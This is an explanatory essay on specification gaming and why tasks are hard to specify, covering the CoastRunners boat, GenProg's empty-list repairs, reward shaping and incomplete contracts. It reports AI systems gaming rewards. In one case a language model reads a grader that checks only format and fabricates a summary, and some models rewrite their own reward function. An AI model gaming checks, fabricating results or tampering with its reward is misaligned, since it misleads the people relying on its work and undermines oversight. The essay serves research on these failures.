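# Why simple tasks are hard to specify, and what that predicts about harder ones

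## What a task specification is and how it can be met in the wrong way

In artificial intelligence, a task specification is whatever defines success for a system. It consists of a reward, a score, a set of tests or a written instruction, together with the environment the system works in. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the specification without producing what the person who set the task wanted. It occurs in trivial tasks as well as hard ones, and the best-known case is a boat race in a video game.

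Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect how well it raced. OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that a program the company trained to maximize the score found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course in the normal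 way.

The *intended outcome* is what the person who sets the task wants, whether or not they say it, which here was a finished race. The *specification* was the game's score and the rest of the game, including where the targets stood and how they came back after a hit. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this broad sense, covering the choice of training environment as well as the reward. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers optimize in place of the intended outcome. Points were a proxy for racing well, and probably a fair one for human players, since nearly all of them try to finish. The *optimizer* is the process that searches for high-scoring behaviour, and an *exploit* is a particular way of scoring well without doing the task, such as circling in the lagoon.

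Designers have little choice but to use proxies, because a learning algorithm needs a mathematical expression to work on. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this expression is nearly always simpler than what the designer wants. Someone may want a robot to move a mug across a room within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The formula they write down favours keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and a wrong final position. The same problem can arise without a computer. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces to exchange for a fish each.

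### How a score becomes behaviour

The CoastRunners result came from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts step by step and receives a number, the reward, as it goes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard model. At time *t* the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. Each state yields a reward *R*ₜ. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected value of the sum *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₘ over an episode of *m* steps. In practice a neural network usually picks the actions, and training gradually adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the network) so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Early on, the boat moves more or less at random and sometimes knocks over targets. The moves that led to those hits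 become more frequent, and after enough repetitions the boat hits targets routinely. Training uses only the sum of rewards, so finishing the race affects the boat's behavior only to the extent that it adds points, while circling in the lagoon earns points for three targets per circle for as long as the episode runs.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolutionary search needs copying, variation and selection. A computer holds a population of candidate designs, copies them with small random changes, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and uses the high scorers as parents of the next generation. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, a researcher might define fitness as the distance the robot covers before it falls. Anything that covers distance will then spread through the population, and a controller that flings the robot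 forward scores as well as one that walks the same distance. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, first learn to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or carries out a job, a *grader* (a program, model or person) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. For open-ended requests, the grader is often a second model that approximates human preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, it can be a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

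A language model can also exploit a score it has never trained on, because it can read how the scoring works. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of small tasks and told them that code would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. The file for one task was empty. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it was supposed to summarize was missing, opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only format, and made up a summary.

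Many researchers would call this *reward hacking*, meaning specification gaming in which the system exploits a reward or a score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, during training or later.

### Four neighbours of specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Behaviour must meet both conditions to count, and much confusion comes from cases that meet only one.

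An agent that is simply incompetent fails to do the intended task, but it doesn't meet the specification either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order in a simulated world. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so it neither did the task nor collected the reward.

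The border is not always this clear. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a small text version of a boat race, in which arrow tiles pay a visible reward and a hidden score measures what the designers want. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini settled into stepping onto a single arrow tile and back off it. Çağatan and Zhao count this as reward hacking, and it resembles what the CoastRunners boat did in the lagoon. But GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 on the visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that drove proper laps, averaged 24.07. GPT-5-mini did worse on the visible reward as well as on the real goal, so it did not game the reward very much, and "stuck" may be a better description. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, achieved a higher game score than human players.

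A welcome surprise is as strange as an exploit but does no harm. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it made a move, move 37, that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing, by Google's figures. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, according to *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's history of the project. The surprise was welcome because the program's training rewarded winning, which was also what the designers wanted.

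Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 at one end of a spectrum. Near the other end they put a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference depends on what someone wanted. For example, a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score has reason to be pleased with the boat in the lagoon.

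In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system still learns to pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they later moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level.

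One difference between this and specification gaming is whether the system is rewarded while it misbehaves. The boat in the lagoon kept scoring points, whereas the CoinRun agent got nothing for running past the coin. The remedies differ too. More training in the same lagoon would only have made the boat better at circling, but Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, with the reward unchanged.

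Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect feedback, which produces specification gaming, from correct feedback that is consistent with several goals, which allows misgeneralisation. The distinction is less clear if "specification" includes the training environment, as it does for Krakovna and colleagues. A set of levels with the coin always in the same place is then a flaw in the specification, and CoinRun looks like a case of both. Some real systems are also hard to classify because nobody knows exactly what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the subject. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred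 answers like this one, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming a reward function. Their real-life example is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. Language models have done something comparable in the laboratory. Anthropic investigated how specification gaming can develop into tampering by training models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, though in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that such an artificial sequence of tasks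 may not arise naturally.

Researchers disagree about how to classify tampering. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as one part of the specification gaming problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that it can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents the reward-rewriting experiment as a combination of the two. The categories overlap because every specification physically exists somewhere, whether as code on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that earns its reward by satisfying drivers. It can give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and there is no clear line between helping drivers and manipulating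 them. CoastRunners is easier to classify because the boat raised its score without altering the score counter.

### Where the recorded cases come from

Many of the cases in this literature come from one list, which Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published in April 2018. She merged other people's collections into a public spreadsheet with a common format and added a form for anyone to submit more examples. She includes behaviour that is clearly a hack, but not solutions that are merely surprising or poor. The list began with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by April 2020.

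Lehman and colleagues compiled one of the collections behind it. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32. Until then, such stories had mostly spread by word of mouth, because researchers tend to fix the bug and move on when an experiment goes wrong in an amusing way. Not all of the 32 are specification gaming; some are solutions that were better than the experimenters had thought possible, or that resembled something in nature. Both collections include only cases that people noticed and thought worth reporting, so they are better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

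### What makes a specification fail

A boat race is a very simple task, but the case alone doesn't show which feature of the situation caused the failure. Rudner and Toner emphasize the task, arguing that the more complex it is, the harder it is to find a good proxy. Krakovna and colleagues point to details of the surroundings that the designer didn't think of, and also to the optimizer, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. These explanations lead to different expectations about harder tasks and more advanced systems, so the question is whether failures grow with task complexity, environment richness or optimizer strength. Task complexity is the number of separate requirements in the intended outcome, not how hard the task is to carry out. Environment richness is the number of different routes to the score that the surroundings allow, including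 routes the designer never considered. Optimizer strength is how thoroughly the optimizer searches for high scores. It differs from a system's general capability, which includes understanding what somebody meant.

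## Unstated conditions: why a short request carries many requirements

Almost anyone who hears "Sort these numbers" knows what to do. The request can be this short because the speaker only has to say what the listener couldn't guess. The listener already knows that all the numbers should still be there afterwards, that none of them should change, and that the job should finish in a reasonable time. An optimizer has none of this background unless somebody provides it through the score, the environment or earlier training. A task that people can request briefly and do easily can therefore still take some care to specify in full.

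### Sorting a list

A person asked to sort the list [3, 1, 1] would return [1, 1, 3]. The obvious way to specify this task is to require ascending order, meaning that an output *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₘ passes if *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *m* − 1. But the empty list also passes, because it has no neighbouring items that could be in the wrong order.

A natural fix is to require as many items in the output as in the input. This excludes the empty list but still allows infinitely many wrong answers. For example, [0, 0, 0] and [7, 8, 9] both have three items in ascending order. A program could pass on every input by counting the items and printing that many zeros.

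We could next require the same set of values. A set ignores repetition, so the set of values in [3, 1, 1] is {1, 3}. Exactly two lists of length three now pass: [1, 1, 3], which is right, and [1, 3, 3], which has a 3 in place of a 1. If the numbers were payments in dollars, the total would have risen from 5 to 7.

The correct requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring exactly as often as before. Together with ascending order, this leaves one possible answer for any list of numbers, because the smallest has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on. The rearrangement requirement also makes the earlier rules about length and values redundant. The finished specification has two conditions and is hardly longer than the first attempt. It was hard to write because each earlier version looked fine until somebody thought of a wrong output that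 satisfied it.

Even the finished version covers only the output. It doesn't require the program to finish in a reasonable time or to leave other files alone. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, it also leaves open whether two customers called Smith should stay in their original order.

### What a repair program did with a sorting test

The empty list has turned up in practice. GenProg, which dates from 2009, repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search, scoring each variant of the code by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described the resulting fix as "always output the empty set" in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). Lehman and colleagues explain that the repaired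 program skipped the sorting code and returned an empty list whatever the input. With more tests, GenProg produced a better repair.

Lehman and colleagues attribute such results to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. Checking that the output is in order is probably quite a good test of a sorting routine written by a human, since a human's mistake will usually leave some items in the wrong place. Hardly anyone would try to fix the routine by making it return nothing, so the test writers had no reason to guard against that.

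Weimer gave several more examples. A small web server called nullhttpd had a bug that let attackers in through POST, which browsers use to send data to a server. The team supplied five tests, such as fetching a page, and GenProg removed POST. With a sixth test, it produced a high-quality repair. In another project, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and one variant deleted the file, output nothing and passed. Weimer recommends asking whether a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes could pass a given test. An empty program would pass any test that only checks that some forbidden text is absent from the output.

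The sorting case was not unusual. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the published repairs from GenProg and two similar systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Not all of these failures can be attributed to missing requirements, however. Most of the repairs didn't even give the right output on the inputs in the test suite, and passed only because the software that evaluated them had errors.

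Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who created GenProg, acknowledge in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that tests are partial by nature, and that someone can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full, unwritten one. They add that a gap may do no harm. For example, one GenProg repair to the directory server OpenLDAP restricted the range of a certain kind of tag to 127, which the developers' own fix did not do. But OpenLDAP has only 30 such tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

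### Exceptions without end

Researchers who tried to give computers common sense met the same difficulty decades earlier. They wanted a program to work out what to do by logical deduction, which meant writing down the conditions under which an action succeeds. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, calls this the *qualification problem*. A rowboat will get someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use and still not have listed them all.

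McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A man who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge, which the puzzle doesn't rule out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak. McCarthy calls him an inventive dunce, but the man's answers resemble what an optimizer produces from a loose specification.

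McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to rewrite the puzzle to exclude all this, because people don't need it rewritten. His remedy is a rule for jumping to conclusions, which he calls *circumscription*. The reasoner conjectures that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, it concludes that there are no other blocks. If nothing in the facts implies a missing oar or any other obstacle, it concludes that the boat will work. Unlike in ordinary logic, an extra premise can remove a conclusion. If the reasoner learns that D is also a block, or that there is a bridge upstream, it withdraws what it had concluded.

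The frame problem, which McCarthy had helped to raise in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object that someone paints blue and then moves from the house to the garden. One rule about painting and one about moving are not enough to prove that the object is still blue, since moving it might have changed its colour. With *M* actions and *N* properties, the programmer has to write almost *M* × *N* extra statements about what each action doesn't change, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. People who ask for a mug to be moved take all of these for granted.

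Both problems help explain why adding clauses to a specification so rarely completes it. Each clause is easy to write, but the list has no natural end. The main reply is that a general default can replace the list. McCarthy (1985) agreed that default reasoning had essentially solved the narrow frame problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as more or less solved today.

A wider problem is working out what is relevant. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. Circumscription also needs common knowledge about boats and rivers to supply its default.

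Defaults about facts also differ from defaults about goals. A robot might correctly predict that its route across a room will knock over a vase, and take that route anyway because its reward doesn't depend on vases. Similarly, the man with the bridge may be right about how to cross the river, but he has misunderstood what the questioner wanted.

### What experts don't think to mention

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for instance, without being able to say how. Such knowledge, which he called *tacit*, suggests that specifications also have gaps because even a single condition may be hard to put into words. In the rowboat example, each condition is easy to state, but no one can list them all.

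Lehman and colleagues describe three projects in which specialists left out something they knew. In the first, an evolutionary algorithm produced a lens system twice as good as designs another algorithm had judged probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In the second, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, got a result that broke another law of physics, and ended the collaboration. The third project tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion in geology. The scores were very high, but the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert who looked at them said that nobody with the smallest experience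 of seismic data could regard them as a solution.

The obvious reply to Polanyi is that experts could have stated much of this knowledge but didn't. A limit on the thickness of a lens takes one line to write. The designers presumably left it out because it never occurred to them that anything would propose a lens that exceeded it. Lehman and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they think ridiculous results can prompt experts to make their knowledge more explicit. The rocks are a better case for Polanyi. The expert could see at once that the layouts were unnatural, but writing a formula for what natural rock looks like is much harder.

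### Wishes and values

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that what a request leaves out lies in human values. His thought experiment uses an imaginary device rather than an AI. The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine. The user sets the probability that each outcome will trigger a reset, and the pump keeps resetting time until an outcome occurs without triggering one. If the probability is 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times for every time it ends up heads.

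The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The device can't process English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he adds a condition against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

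Yudkowsky argues that no list of such conditions would be long enough. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother in it, or never think of it, because they can foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because they have a stored rule against it. Each added condition records only one such judgement, so a complete list would need a verdict on every possible course of events. Stating the underlying aim, that she should live, would also be insufficient, because the son cares about her health and her state of mind too, and would accept the loss of the family dog to save her but not the death of an innocent stranger. All of this could in principle be written down, since a brain is finite, but it would be long, and he can't know in advance which parts will matter in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

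The pump makes no factual mistakes, so better knowledge of the world would not help here. This is the main difference from the frame problem. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky objects to people who cite the essay as proof that he expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that his point was about how much such a machine would have to want, not what it could predict. Language models now often understand brief requests, but that is at most a partial answer to him.

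A better objection is that a modest wish would usually bring the fire brigade, because a rescue is far more likely than an explosion. Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters bring the mother out, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her clear. If the son asks only that she be outside within 20 minutes, the pump favours both outcomes equally, and the firefighters remain 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely only if the pump favours it more than 10,000 times as strongly, which can happen in the story because the son rewarded distance without any limit. The modest wish would still do little to prevent a fall from a window, which is not so rare in a fire. Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complicated survives this objection, but his conclusion that no wish is safe also depends on how strongly the pump favours some outcomes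 over others.

### How people manage with short contracts

Economics and law best explain how people get by with short requests that leave out so much. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A perfect contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have known for decades that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves conditions unstated. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

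Some of these gaps arise for the same reasons as in the rowboat and lenses examples. People can't think of everything, and working out and drafting extra terms takes time and money. A term may also be useless because no court could check whether someone had kept it. The equivalent for a machine is a reward that engineers don't yet know how to implement. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose so they can decide later, when they expect to know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a mistake.

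Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, then encounters a vase in its path when it starts work. Its reward counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or at least feel ashamed if she broke it. They describe avoiding the vase as an implied term that law and custom add to the contract. The term's requirements depend on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody minds about the vase. In a hard case, the worker and her employer may both be unsure, and a court has to decide.

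Yudkowsky looks for the missing content in the mind of the person who makes the wish, and Polanyi looks for it in the skill of the expert. The contract account goes further, because in a contract some of that content belongs to the surrounding society and some doesn't exist until a dispute comes up.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the main objection to their analogy themselves. A worker has her own interests, so the contract has to give her a reason to serve her employer, whereas a machine's designer simply chooses its goal. They answer that an imperfect reward gives the machine a different goal from the designer's, which creates a conflict of interest. That seems right, but the analogy is weaker for remedies. Fines and dismissal don't deter a box-carrying robot, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties seem difficult to carry over. They would like machines to predict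 which actions a community would condemn and to count those as losses. The designer would then not have to list the conditions, but would have to build a predictor that got them right, including in the case of the medical equipment.

### Requests that really are complete

Some short requests are complete as stated, even though carrying them out can be extremely hard. "Win at chess" is one. The rules give the legal moves in every position and define checkmate, and a person who wants only to win will be content with any legal win. The same is true of Go. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished people who knew the game well, but nobody had to change the specification afterwards.

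A game's specification is complete partly because the rules settle in advance what a player can do and what counts as success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of early AI similarly noted that its successes came in narrow domains such as chess, or in miniature worlds where the possibly relevant facts were fixed and known. Puzzles are limited in the same way, but by convention. McCarthy points out that readers of the river puzzle may assume that nothing exists beyond what the text and common sense imply. Someone on a real riverbank, approached by six people with this problem, would treat that assumption as a guess and might look around for a bridge.

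The other part is that the person asking doesn't mind how the game is won. Yudkowsky compares listing every way a wish could go wrong to programming a chess machine with a move for every possible position. Nobody could do either, but chess doesn't require it, because the definition of checkmate is short and applies to every position. No one has an equally short definition of a good rescue. Even in chess, the person asking may care about more than the result. A father playing against his six-year-old daughter probably cares more about whether she enjoys the game than about winning, so "win at chess" leaves out what matters most to him.

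A request that fully describes a game can still be incomplete when computers play it. The tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponents came from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved program made a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and forfeited the match. The move arguably broke no rule of the game, since an infinite board does have squares that far out. But because the programs ran on real computers, one could also win by making the other crash.

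Whether a definition of sorting is a complete request also depends on what the program can do. If it can only return a list, asking for the input rearranged in ascending order is enough. GenProg's variants ran on an ordinary computer and could also delete files, and one of them deleted the file of correct answers, so even a perfect definition of sorting would not have been enough.

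## Substitute rewards: when the real goal cannot be learned from or measured

Sometimes a designer can define success in one line without omitting anything important, but still has to write a substitute reward for the system to optimize. One reason is that a learning algorithm may never succeed by chance, so a reward for success gives it nothing to learn from. Another is that people may be able to recognize success, such as a summary that reads well, but no program can measure it.

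### A correct reward that taught nothing

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. The obvious reward was 1 for every step on which one brick sat on the other and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, given only when the whole task is done. It matched what the researchers wanted, but no agent learned the full task from it.

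An arm that moves at random will hardly ever grasp a brick, lift it, carry it to the right spot and fit it in place within 7.5 seconds. Every attempt therefore scores 0, and training has no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another.

The arm could learn each half of the task separately. With a sparse reward for lifting the brick, the first successful controllers appeared after about 2,000 attempts. When the brick started in the gripper and the arm only had to stack it, they appeared after about 1,300. The full task was difficult because the arm had to do both in the same attempt. If an arm moving at random lifted the brick once in 1,000 attempts, and stacked a brick it already held once in 1,000, it would do both about once in a million.

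Popov and colleagues therefore added *shaping rewards*, which reward partial progress so that the system has something to learn from early on. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1.0 for stacking it. When the researchers rewarded only lifting and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it got no further. It learned the whole task only when they added rewards that rose smoothly, up to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the second.

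Popov and colleagues report three failures from when they were designing these rewards. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The third is the flipped brick from Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum, which happened because Popov's team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

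Rough arithmetic shows why an arm might keep holding the brick instead of stacking it. With the final values and 100 steps remaining, an arm that keeps holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. An arm that tries to stack it earns nearly 100 if it succeeds quickly, and nothing if it drops the brick out of reach. Trying therefore earns more on average only if it works more than about a quarter of the time, which is unlikely for an arm that has barely begun to practise. Stacking would still earn the most once the arm was skilled, but the arm would lose reward while learning how.

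All three failures came from the rewards for partial progress. The reward for stacked bricks had been correct from the start, and Popov and colleagues found another way to make it usable. They let their previously trained controller run for a random number of steps before the learning agent took over. Sometimes the brick was almost in place by then, and even clumsy movements had a fair chance of stacking it. With these starts, the sparse reward was sufficient, and every training run learned to stack within a million steps, the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. With ordinary starts and the full set of shaping rewards, learning took up to ten million steps.

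Better exploration can therefore make specification easier, because a designer whose system sometimes succeeds can simply reward success. But Popov and colleagues needed a controller that could already stack, which had to come from some other method. A cruder approach, starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper, did not enable the system to learn from the sparse reward. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could take the controller's place.

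### Going round in circles

Rewarding progress towards a goal can also give an agent a higher score for never reaching it. Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal worth 10 points, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 3 + 10 = 13 points and ends the episode. Stepping forward and back earns 1 point for every two steps, or 50 points over 100 steps, so it scores higher than walking straight to the goal in any episode longer than 26 steps.

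Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a passage from their paper reporting that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On such a circle, the agent earned rewards for the half or so of each lap when it headed towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest.

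The natural repair is to charge for every step away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

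Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, so if γ is 0.99, it loses about 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* does not change which behaviour is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the designer can assume nothing about the environment or its rewards, only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward.

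For simplicity, assume no discounting (γ = 1). If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent three steps away starts at −3. A step towards the goal earns (−2) − (−3) = +1, and the step back earns (−3) − (−2) = −1. These rewards cancel, as they do around any loop, because the agent returns to the potential where it started. Reaching the goal earns 3 in total by any route. The agent that arrives therefore has 13 points, while the agent that paces for 100 steps has none.

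With discounting, a loop can earn a small shaping reward. If γ = 0.99, the step forward earns 1.02 and the step back earns −0.97, for a total of about 0.06 after the second reward is discounted. But each repetition counts for less than the one before, so an agent that paces forever collects only 3 in total. An agent that walks to the goal also collects exactly 3 from shaping, plus the reward for arriving. In general, the discounted shaping rewards along a path of *T* steps add up to γ*ᵀ*Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_T the last. The potentials in between cancel because each is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every way of behaving and cannot make one better than another.

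Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in an experiment. Their agent saw only the squares near it and had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only gap in a wall or, in a second task, in a line of lava. One bonus rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 training runs with this bonus, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every test. They calculated that going back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal. When they turned the same distance into a potential, the agent learned to get past the wall in all ten runs and made progress with the lava in seven out of ten.

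However, the theorem concerns only which behaviour is best, and an agent may not find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as giving the agent that potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a poor one can mislead the agent for a long time.

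Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task shows how this can happen. Straight-line distance doesn't account for the lava, so a potential based on it gave no clear benefit over the sparse reward. It also caused more deaths early in training: 53 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava, against about 23 per cent without shaping. The guarantee requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava, but it was negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned a reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same amount for dying as for reaching the goal, so dying was never the best policy, but an agent early in training had not yet learned this.

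A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles worked much better with the lava. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view in the wall task, 3 of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. They tested one explanation, but it could not account for the loops by itself, and they did not establish the cause.

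The theorem also preserves the designer's original reward, whether good or bad. The CoastRunners boat would have kept circling under any potential, because its points came from the game's own score. The Lego arm's underlying reward was correct, so a potential might have helped more. With γ = 1, it would have rewarded the arm once for lifting the brick and taken that reward back if the arm dropped it, so the arm could not have kept collecting reward by holding the brick. But the designers would still have had to find a potential that led the arm all the way to stacking the bricks.

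### Thirty experts and a tiny task

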